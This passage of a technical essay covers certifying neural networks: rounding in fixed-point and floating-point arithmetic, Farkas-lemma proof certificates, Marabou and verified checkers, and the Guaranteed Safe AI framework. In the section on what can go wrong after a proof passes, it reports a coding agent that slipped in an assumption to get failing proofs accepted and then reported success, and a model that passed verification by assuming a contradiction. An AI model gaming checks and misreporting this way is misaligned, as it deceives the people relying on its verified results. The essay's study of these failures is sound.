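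One remedy is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where every number is a multiple of a fixed step. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every product is a multiple of 1/256. Integer hardware adds these products exactly unless a total becomes too large to store, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Single precision can represent every multiple of 1/256 up to 65,536, so additions below that limit are exact too. For hardware that does round, Jia and Rinard suggest rounding each total to the nearest multiple, which removes the error if it is always less than half the spacing between multiples.

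A fixed-point network still has to round back to multiples of 1/16 between layers, but it does so by a fixed rule that the verifier can model. In 2020 Jia and Rinard noted that there was much less research on training and verifying such networks than on training and verifying ordinary ones. These networks can also be less accurate. The 2026 competition included three traffic-sign classifiers in which most or all weights are 1 or −1. The one with only such weights recognised 81.54 percent of German signs. The other two reached 95 and 96 percent, but they used larger images and had hundreds or thousands of real-valued parameters.

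Another possibility is to keep floating-point arithmetic and allow for every order of addition at once, as Zombori and colleagues think a verifier must when the order can vary. If a program adds n numbers in any order, the total differs from the exact sum by at most about

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their sizes),

where u is 2^−24 in single precision. For 2^24, 1 and −2^24 the allowance is about 4, so the total must lie roughly between −3 and 5. This range contains both 0 and 1, and the verifier correctly refuses to certify that the output is above 0.5.

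Most networks add numbers of more moderate size, so the rounding allowance is much smaller. Murray's repaired Lipschitz check includes such an allowance and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10. But the formula covers only plain addition. Winograd convolution computes different intermediate sums, so it needs its own analysis. Jia and Rinard therefore want sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

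The developer can also fix the environment and certify only the program that runs there. Hwang and colleagues define a network this way, adding each unit's products strictly from left to right, and apply interval arithmetic to the rounded operations themselves. They prove that for any robust classifier on floating-point inputs, some floating-point network gives identical answers and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic. The theorem does not provide a way to train such a network. They report that on CIFAR-10 the best provably robust networks are less than 63 percent accurate, while ordinary ones exceed 99 percent.

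A certificate for a fixed environment applies only to that environment. Strict left-to-right addition gives up much of the speed of parallel hardware, and a new library version or chip may change the arithmetic. Fixing the environment is reasonable for an aircraft controller, whose software changes rarely and only under supervision. For a model that a company runs on several kinds of hardware and updates every week, a bound on rounding error that holds for every order of addition is more useful, provided the margins are larger than that bound.

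## Certificates that a small program can re-check

With outward rounding, PyRAT solved only one of nine test problems in the time allowed. Developers can avoid this slowdown by leaving a fast verifier's arithmetic as it is and having the verifier write out evidence for every "yes" answer. A much smaller program, called a proof checker, then tests the evidence. If rounding or a bug caused an error in the verifier, its evidence should fail the test. dReal's proofs work this way, and so did much of Flyspeck.

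When a verifier answers "no", it already gives a counterexample. Without a certificate, trusting a "yes" would require proving the verifier itself correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a mature verifier, which is a complex program that runs on several platforms (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*).

### The Farkas lemma

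Suppose someone asks for a number x that is at most 1 and at least 2. Write the two conditions as x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2. Adding them gives

0 ≤ −1,

which is false, so no such x exists. Anyone can check this without knowing how its author thought of adding the two lines.

With more unknowns, we may have to multiply the inequalities by positive numbers before adding them. If some choice of nonnegative multipliers cancels every unknown and leaves 0 ≤ c with c negative, then no values satisfy all the inequalities. The converse is also true, though harder to prove. If a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution, then such multipliers exist, a result known as the Farkas lemma. So if a linear problem has no counterexample, some list of multipliers proves it.

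Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, uses two further facts to keep such certificates exact and short. First, if the coefficients are fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too. A network's weights are floating-point numbers, and every floating-point number is a fraction, so the checker never has to round. Second, with d unknowns, at most d + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero, however many inequalities there are.

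### Two ReLU units in exact fractions

Gokavarapu's main example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

z₁ = max(0, x₁ − 3/4) and z₂ = max(0, x₂ − 3/4).

The claim is that z₁ + z₂ is never more than 1/2.

As in bound propagation, we first put a straight line above each ReLU. As x goes from 0 to 1, max(0, x − 3/4) starts at 0, stays there until x = 3/4, and then rises to 1/4. The line from the first value to the last is x/4, and the graph never goes above it. Each unit therefore satisfies z ≤ x/4, and four inequalities are enough for the proof:

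| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 1/4 |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | 1/4 |
| z₁ − x₁/4 ≤ 0 | 1 |
| z₂ − x₂/4 ≤ 0 | 1 |

When we multiply and add, x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2. The margin 1/2 − z₁ − z₂ is therefore never negative, but it is zero at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

The same multipliers can refute a supposed counterexample. Suppose someone claims that z₁ + z₂ is at least 7/12 somewhere. We add this as a fifth inequality, −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −7/12, with multiplier 1. The left side cancels to 0 and the right side is 1/2 − 7/12, which gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12.

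For this step Gokavarapu prints the multipliers 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which are wrong. They leave −x₁/4 − x₂/4 on the left instead of 0, so the paper's own checking procedure would reject them. The multipliers 1/4, 1/4, 1, 1 and 1 work. The conclusion is true, but the printed multipliers don't prove it, and a human reader could easily miss the error.

### Proofs from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, made the verifier Marabou produce evidence of this kind. Marabou splits the problem into cases by whether a ReLU unit is off (input at most 0) or on. Once it has fixed enough units, the remaining inequalities are linear and contradict each other. The proof is a tree of these cases, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

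Their toy network takes x₁ from 2 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1, and computes

a₁ = x₁ − x₂, h = max(0, a₁), a₂ = −2h, y = max(0, a₂).

Can y lie between 0.25 and 0.5? The tree has three ends:

- If the first unit is off, a₁ is at most 0. But x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first unit is on and the second is off, y is 0. But y has to be at least 0.25.
- If both are on, a₂ is at least 0. But a₂ is −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2.

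The checker confirms that each split in the tree covers both cases of a ReLU in the network, and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction. A false property can't pass this test. In a ReLU version of g, for example, every tree has a branch containing x = 0.5034, where g is negative. The network's values at that point satisfy all the inequalities on the branch, so no choice of multipliers can give a contradiction.

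Marabou also tightens the bounds on its variables thousands of times during a search, and storing a proof of each step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two lists of multipliers per variable, which can be used to derive its current lower and upper bounds from the bounds set by the problem and the splits. Some deductions about a ReLU are not sums of inequalities. If a unit's output is at most 5, for instance, so is its input. The proof records these as separate lemmas, and the checker needs a list of the permitted rules.

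Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision networks, where Marabou proved 113 of 180 properties. The proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends, and the checker rejected 77 of them. For 97 of the 113 properties, every branch passed. They then gave the 77 failures to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that avoids rounding. It took under 20 seconds on each and confirmed that Marabou's answer was right, even though its proof was wrong there. Producing the proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average.

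The proofs left out Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies a problem before the search starts. They can also become very long. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units, so recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for ways to shorten the proofs. No method is likely to keep every proof short, because doing so would imply that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal.

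### A checker with a proof of its own

Isac and colleagues proposed trusting their checker because it mostly traverses a tree and adds up rows, and never divides. But *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that the checker inside Marabou is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding could make a total that is really 0 come out slightly negative, and the checker would then accept a contradiction that doesn't exist.

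Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that computes with exact numbers. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, no values satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU conditions at its root. The proof starts at the leaves, using the easy half of the Farkas lemma (valid multipliers rule out a solution). It then works back towards the root, showing at each split that any solution must fall into one of the two cases.

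They compared the two checkers on proofs for a vehicle collision network and a robot controller:

| | Collision network | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou, average time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. The verified checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou had taken to find the proof, and on the collision network it took about 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to their use of lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to search.

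Desmartin and colleagues checked only proofs smaller than 5 megabytes, which excluded 17 from the collision network and 33 from the robot controller. Both networks are smaller than the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks and far smaller than the largest ones in the 2026 competition. The researchers also switched off the lemmas about ReLU bounds, which Marabou needs for larger problems. The new checker can process these lemmas, but nobody has yet proved that part of the checker sound. Marabou produces no proofs for networks with smooth functions, including ordinary transformers. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Marabou issued its false certificates on small vision transformers.

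Verified checkers can be fast. *Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs* (Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) describes one, written in Rocq, for solvers that handle scheduling and similar problems. It usually checks a proof faster than the solver found it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes verified checkers that AI agents wrote for several kinds of solver. The one for formulas of true-or-false variables is as fast as the best unverified checker on one processor thread, and faster on eight. These checkers work on logical steps and whole numbers rather than large tables of fractions, so a checker for networks may not become as fast. But Imandra's lists probably account for much of the factor of 8,000.

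### One definition for running and proving

A proof from Marabou is about a list of equations derived from the trained network. Typically, one program exports the network from PyTorch to a standard file, and another converts that file into the verifier's own format. Either step can change the network slightly, for example by treating the edges of an image differently. The proof would then be correct for the altered network but might not hold for the one in use.

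*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conversion by defining the network once, inside the proof assistant Lean, as a graph of basic operations such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. Users can run the graph, train it, compute bounds for it and prove theorems about it. They can also choose whether it uses exact real numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals. Other programs, such as α,β-CROWN, may propose bounds, which Lean checks against the same graph.

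Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are unsuitable for proofs because Lean's kernel cannot check proofs about them. TorchLean has its own model of single precision, which defines the result of each basic operation bit by bit. George and colleagues proved that each of these operations gives the correctly rounded exact result, as long as nothing overflows or is undefined. This makes it possible to prove properties of a network that uses rounded arithmetic, rather than an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic. But the model is very slow. One stage in refining a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 20 minutes with the bit-level model.

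TorchLean can pass operations to code on a graphics card for speed. It can also get bounds on functions such as the exponential from Arb, a library for high-precision interval arithmetic. Lean has verified neither the graphics card code nor Arb, and George and colleagues list both as outside assumptions. The graphics card assumption is strong, since parallel code may add numbers in a different order from the model.

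The certified results so far are small. For a digit classifier with no hidden layers, Lean confirmed that 318 of 360 test images keep their correct label under small changes. On 30 competition-style problems for larger digit networks, TorchLean's own linear bounds certified six, while α-CROWN, running outside Lean, found bounds good enough for 13. The program that computed TorchLean's bounds used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, so the kernel did not check the arithmetic. The six certificates are therefore weaker than theorems, although George and colleagues describe them as verified in Lean.

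### A water wave proposed by a neural network

Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026), in *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, used a neural network only to find a candidate solution for waves that travel along deep water without changing shape, under gravity and surface tension. They trained the network to satisfy the wave equation and converted its answer into a sum of 150 cosines and a constant. They then improved the coefficients with a standard numerical method and fixed them as exact fractions.

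Shavit and colleagues certified that this sum very nearly solves the equation at every point. Let R(u) be the amount by which it fails at u. At the sampled points, R was never larger than about 2.0 × 10^−14, but sampling does not bound R between those points. They therefore used Arb to enclose R and its first six derivatives at two million points, and bounded how much R could change between neighbouring points. This proved that R is at most 1.78 × 10^−13 everywhere, about nine times the sampled maximum. The computation took just under three hours.

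Lean then checks the step from these numbers to the final theorem. It assumes the bound on R over one period of the wave and a bound that keeps a denominator in the equation away from zero, and from these it proves that the bound on R holds along the whole wave. Shavit and colleagues also proved in Lean many of the general estimates behind the interval program, but Lean does not repeat the computation or check that the program applies the estimates correctly.

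A large language model helped substantially with both the interval program and the Lean proofs. Shavit and colleagues argue that the result does not depend on the model's reliability, because interval arithmetic guarantees the numbers and the Lean kernel checks the deductions. This holds for the deductions, since the kernel would reject a faulty step whoever wrote it, but it does not fully hold for the interval program. Arb guarantees each operation, but if the program left out a correction term, it could produce a false bound, which the Lean proof would use as an assumption. Readers therefore have to audit or trust the program, even though it has hundreds of lines and Shavit and colleagues consider it too long and delicate for ordinary peer review. Immler removed the need to audit or trust the code for much of Tucker's computation by proving the solver correct.

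The theorem also does not prove that an exact wave exists near the candidate. Shavit and colleagues prove a counterpart to only one of Lanford's two inequalities, the one showing that the approximate solution is nearly right, and they present it as a step towards an existence proof.

### The trusted bases compared

Each of these systems leaves something unchecked. Philipp's agents keep a list of such items, called a trust manifest, for everything they produce. The table lists these items for the systems above, except for hardware and operating systems, which all the systems rely on.

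| System | What a program checks | What we still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, C++ checker | Splits and multipliers, with rounding | The checker, its compiler and its rounding; Marabou's preprocessing; the conversion of the network into equations |
| Marabou, Imandra checker | Splits and multipliers, exactly | Imandra; Marabou's preprocessing; the conversion of the network into equations |
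| TorchLean | Proposed bounds, against one definition of the network | Lean; the import of networks trained elsewhere; Arb, graphics-card code and built-in floating-point numbers wherever a result uses them |
| Water wave | Deductions from two numerical bounds | Lean; Arb; the interval program |
| Philipp's checkers | Solvers' answers, usually with two separate checkers | Isabelle and its code generator; the part of the Rust verifier that reads programs; compilers; file readers; the code that prints the verdict |

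In every case, people also have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Apart from TorchLean's single-precision model, none of the systems that certify networks accounts for rounding in the deployed network, so even a correct Imandra proof applies only to exact arithmetic.

The systems in the table prove different things, so it can't be used to rank them, but it does show where more checking would help each one most. For the water wave, this is the interval program, since Lean's part of the argument is already secure. For Marabou with the Imandra checker, it is the conversion of the network, which Desmartin and colleagues plan to cover next.

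### What can go wrong after the proof passes

Anyone can make a proof assistant accept a false theorem by adding an axiom that implies it. The water-wave proof openly declares its two numerical assumptions as axioms. By contrast, Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that added an assumption to get failing proof steps accepted and then reported success. In another project, a model learned to pass verification by assuming a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Such assumptions are easy to find if somebody looks, because a program can list every axiom and assumption that a proof uses. Philipp's system compares this list with the manifest and rejects any difference.

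A proof about a checker may also leave out part of the program that people run. In a test of an earlier version of one of Philipp's checkers, swapping two exit commands made the program print "verified" for every proof it should have rejected. The altered program still passed verification, because the theorem covered the decision but not the code that reported it. In the current version, a swapped or missing exit command makes verification fail, but the few lines that print the verdict are still trusted without proof. When Philipp tested the whole system with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack. The surrounding tools, which guard the specifications and enforce the process, failed in six places and had to be repaired.

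A checker has to read the original problem as well as the proof. Philipp found a solver that produced valid proofs of a different problem from the one it had been given, and a checker that read only the proofs would accept them. Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, tested how much a separate specification helps, using a simulation of the electric field around an electrode in heart tissue. Dovelos put five one-line bugs into a correct solver. All five versions passed the usual test of whether the answer settles down on finer grids, but the certificate checker caught every one. One bug treated a grounded boundary as insulating and changed the result by only 0.2 percent. The checker caught it because the specification gave the right boundary. If the specification had contained the same mistake, the checker would have certified the wrong answer.

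Proof checkers and proof assistants have bugs too. Philipp found faults in three proof checkers, including the widely used drat-trim, that could make them accept false proofs. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle/HOL accepted certain circular combinations of definitions from which a user could prove a contradiction. Isabelle's developers later added a check to exclude them. Such bugs rarely affect honest work, because a proof has to trigger them. They matter more when an AI system searches for anything that passes, since it may find a bug that no person would come across. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written checker is a good defence, because a false proof would then have to get past both.

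## From a proved inequality to a claim about safety

Two aircraft can still collide even after independent checkers have both confirmed that f(x) is positive for all x in D. The inequality covers only a network's outputs, and no solver checks the step from those outputs to what happens in the air.

### What a collision-avoidance proof leaves open

Suppose another aircraft is straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and the two are flying directly at each other, each at 960 feet per second or more. Let D be the set of inputs that describe such situations to an ACAS Xu network. The network issues the advisory with the lowest score, so let f be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores. If f is positive on D, the network never issues "clear of conflict" in these situations. Researchers often test verifiers on a property much like this one.

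The aircraft are closing at 1,920 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from collision. The proof rules out one absurd answer but does not show that the network's actual answer would help, and with so little time left, probably no answer would.

An advisory other than "clear of conflict" can still be a turn in the wrong direction, so a claim that the aircraft stay apart needs a specification about the distance between them rather than about scores.

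A safety claim also needs a larger D. The proofs together have to cover every approach, including the earlier moments when a turn would still work. They also have to cover the values the network receives, which may differ from the true ones. If distance readings can be off by 50 feet, covering true distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet takes a D that runs from 1,450 to 1,850. No choice of D covers a third aircraft, because the five inputs describe only one intruder.

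Finally, a safety claim requires a model of how quickly the pilot reacts, how sharply the aircraft turns, and what the other aircraft does. The claim covers a sequence of advisories, because the network issues new ones as the situation changes.

Image certificates also prove less than a safety claim requires. A proof that a stop sign keeps its label when each pixel changes by up to two brightness steps covers a little camera noise, but not snow on the sign, which changes the picture far more. The proof also doesn't show that the car will brake when it recognizes the sign.

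Engineers set out the whole argument in a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists what makes formal verification good evidence in a safety case. The criteria include sound proofs, but also a match between the verified model and the implemented system, traceable assumptions, and coverage of the critical properties.

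### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that makes the missing parts explicit. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. They point out that without a world model, we can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, but we often care about outcomes.

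In one proposal for a self-driving car, the specification is a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. The world model is a set of traffic scenarios, with models of the car's other parts, other road users, the weather and human preferences. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over that follows a smaller set of core rules and makes weaker assumptions about the road.

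Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models run from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification covers every possible world and so needs no model. A learned black-box simulator is at level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. Specifications run from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, and level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. The verifier scale is the longest:

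| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests |
| 3 | Runs tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Searches automatically for failures, guided by the system's responses |
| 5 | Does the same, guided also by its internal states |
| 6 | Would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6, for example by trying the likeliest failures early |
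| 8 | Adds a formula for how much it has covered at any given time |
| 9 | Proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |
| 10 | Does so with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only levels 8 to 10 of its verification scale as strong guarantees. Searches at levels 1 to 5 can find failures but put no upper bound on how many remain. Methods at levels 6 and 7 are guaranteed to reach complete coverage only after infinite time, so when a run stops after a week, nobody knows how much it has missed. Level 8 adds a formula for how much a finite run could have missed.

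Level 10 resembles Tymoczko's demand that a person be able to survey a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues don't insist on level 10. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, because a small proof checker can confirm the proof.

The scale's definitions are enough to place most results from Lipschitz bounds and delta-complete solvers, although it mentions neither. With a proven Lipschitz constant, each check covers a region of known size. An unfinished run is level 8 because we can calculate which part of D is still uncovered, and the result is level 9 once the regions cover D. With a constant estimated from sampled slopes, the same calculation is only a search guided by the network's internals, so it belongs at about level 5, even if its output looks like a proof. An "unsat" answer from a delta-complete solver is level 9, and a run that stops early with a list of boxes still to examine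 is level 8. These placements all assume that the program handles rounding correctly.

Sampled checks are harder to place. Random testing alone is level 3. The zero-failure bound adds a number that holds after finitely many tests, as level 8 requires, but it only bounds the share of inputs that fail. It does not guarantee that f is positive everywhere. Level 10 is rare, but our completing-the-square proof that x² − x + 0.26 is positive qualifies.

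A high verifier level can hide a low level elsewhere. The ACAS Xu proof above has a verifier at level 9 and a specification at level 3. The inequality concerns only the network, so it holds in every possible world. But anyone who offers the same proof as evidence that aircraft won't collide is relying on a world model at level 0.

### When the world model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include doubts about the model in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone proves that the system meets its specification for n steps of the model. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. So it is right at all n steps, and the proof applies to the real world, with probability at least

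(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001, the lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe is 90.5 percent for 100 steps, 36.8 percent for 1,000 and less than 0.005 percent for 10,000. The actual probability may be higher, since a system can stay safe even when its model is wrong.

The multiplication requires ε to limit the chance of an error *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the chances may add up, because errors at different steps could occur in different runs. The chance of a run with no errors is then guaranteed only to be at least 1 − nε. With ε = 0.001, that is 90 percent for 100 steps and zero for 1,000.

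Long missions therefore need extremely accurate models. If an aircraft's network issues one advisory a second, a ten-hour flight has 36,000 steps. Meeting Butler and Finelli's target of one failure in a billion such flights would require an ε of about 3 × 10^−14. Confirming that by counting the model's errors would take roughly 30 billion hours of error-free flight, as many as testing the complete system would. The proof moves the statistical problem from the controller to the world model, which helps only if there is better evidence for the model, such as well-tested physics, than a count of its errors.

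Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but a thousand runs of 100 steps carry as much total risk as one run of 100,000, unless people improve the model between runs. The run-time monitors they propose would help more, because an error that a monitor catches in time does no harm if the backup system is safe.

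ε also depends on the AI system using the model, because a system that searches for plans that look good in the model will tend to find the places where the model errs in the system's favour. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this effect in specifications, citing Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target), but the effect applies to world models too.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

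Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs about the physical world are achievable in the near term. For example, engineers formally verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

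Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Predicting precisely what a new virus does would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We also lack the starting data for such a simulation, and mapping a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

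One commenter objected that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make, because they mention machines that cannot make *certain* pathogens. Their paper makes both claims. Comparing an order with a list of known sequences is an ordinary computation, and one could plausibly prove that the machine always does it. But in another of their examples, an AI system verifies that a sequence's "risk of harmful applications" stays below a bound, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's objection applies fully to that example.

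A proof doesn't need precise predictions. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people by a set of possible behaviours and require the specification to hold for all of them. In the aircraft example, the proof could cover every turn the other aircraft can physically make. As with interval arithmetic, too wide a range can prevent a proof but can't make it false. This works when the range of behaviour is known and the system can tolerate all of it. For an unfamiliar DNA sequence, a safe range of possible effects would probably include a deadly disease, so the verifier would reject nearly everything new.

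Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, where nobody can audit it. A verifier also has to cover every plan the system might choose, whereas an attacker needs only one that works.

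Steve Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday life. Others in the discussion answered that nobody has derived how water freezes from those laws without also relying on observations. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, a verifier needs a model it can compute with, and engineers build those from approximations and measurements. Omohundro's stronger point is that we don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because we can design new ones to be easy to verify.

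### Can anyone specify harm?

A perfect world model would not determine which outcomes count as harmful. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, which can be a genuine photograph shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

The difficulty arises even in software. A commenter on Dickson's post imagines a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. We could prove that the program does what its owner wants, but to prove that it harms nothing else, we would have to describe everything that could go wrong in every system it might contact.

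Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative rules that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as giving the AI no incentive to influence the outside world. Such rules are easier to state, but they forbid much of what people want AI to do. Specifying the whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to formalise than "the camera recognises pedestrians". Dalrymple and colleagues also note that most other approaches to AI safety have to formalise what a system should aim for. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't make a proof about the wrong specification more useful.

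Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but thought major help against serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. For software, that now looks too pessimistic. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (Fonseca) describes work to prove programs for graphics cards correct, along with other projects on hardware. None of this work provides a model of the human body.

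Dickson's remaining point is still a problem. A buyer can check a proof about a machine but can't easily tell whether the proof describes the machine in front of them, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. This would help show that a machine hasn't been altered, but someone would still have to establish that it matched the proof when it left the factory.

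### ARIA's programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the most direct attempt to put these ideas into practice, the £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple launched it, and Nora Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

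ARIA has changed its plan considerably. It cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI models because Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the necessary skills (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where eight projects now share £22 million. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

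ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. But the programme has moved to where Dickson's objections are weakest, because engineers can describe a processor far more exactly than anyone can describe a patient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) promises proof that a system's behaviour is "confined to its specification", which is a realistic aim for software. An earlier American programme provides a good precedent. Its verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

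Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. She expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so ARIA is also funding ways for people to audit them. Its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects included a separate track for adversarial evaluation, which is sensible because an attacker can exploit whatever the specification left out.

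### How far proofs reach for language models

Even the verifier's part is difficult for language models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by using knowledge of how a network works inside. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention layer and 8,320 weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They proved lower bounds on accuracy over all 16,777,216 possible inputs, treated as equally likely. These bounds limit the probability of failure but don't prove that failure never happens.

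| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks attend most to the largest number and copy it, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. The second proof therefore considers only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst order. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The third proof also simplifies the network's internal calculations. It has to treat whatever the explanation leaves out as noise that does as much damage as possible, so the bound drops sharply.

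Gross and colleagues identify this noise as the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models. If nobody knows how small unexplained effects combine, the bound has to cover the case where they reinforce one another, and that worst case can grow from one component to the next until the bound is useless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

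Proofs like these are limited by how well people understand the network, as well as by computing power. The work in the second proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the input length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words and inputs of 1,000 words, that is about 10^20 operations, which is a lot but possible. Running every input would take so many runs that the number has 4,699 digits. But the second proof depends on a nearly complete explanation of a one-layer network with a single task, and no one has such an explanation for a working chatbot.

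Much larger networks have certificates, but for narrower claims. The 2026 verification competition included networks of up to 138 million parameters, Lipschitz methods have reached a billion, the size of a small language model, and randomized smoothing has no size limit. But the Lipschitz and smoothing certificates cover only small changes to one input. The closest equivalent for text, Xie and Alanwar's work on synonyms in film reviews, uses networks with only two layers. A similar proof for a chatbot might show that rewording a dangerous request does not turn a refusal into an answer. It would cover only the rewordings in D, and the chatbot could still give harmful advice in reply to an innocent question.

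Some researchers would rather not prove anything about the language model. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes extracting the algorithm a small network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code, and proving that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. Omohundro would leave the AI system unverified but require it to supply, with each design or program, a proof that a trusted checker can test. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries already work in roughly this way. The method suits code because people can write down what the code must do. When a chatbot advises a patient to stop taking a medicine, there is no comparable specification to prove the advice against.

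## What a comparable standard would require, and the case against it

A standard of rigor can't help when nobody can write down what a chatbot must avoid, because there is no safety property to certify. But many networks have a precise safety property, and developers publish certificates for them without agreed rules about what a certificate should include. The policy of the *Annals of Mathematics* is a reasonable place to start, because its editors also had to judge results that depend on computations too long to read.

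### The journal's conditions, applied to networks

The conditions below are inferred from the policy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, with two additions for systems that people build and use. No regulator or standards body has adopted them.

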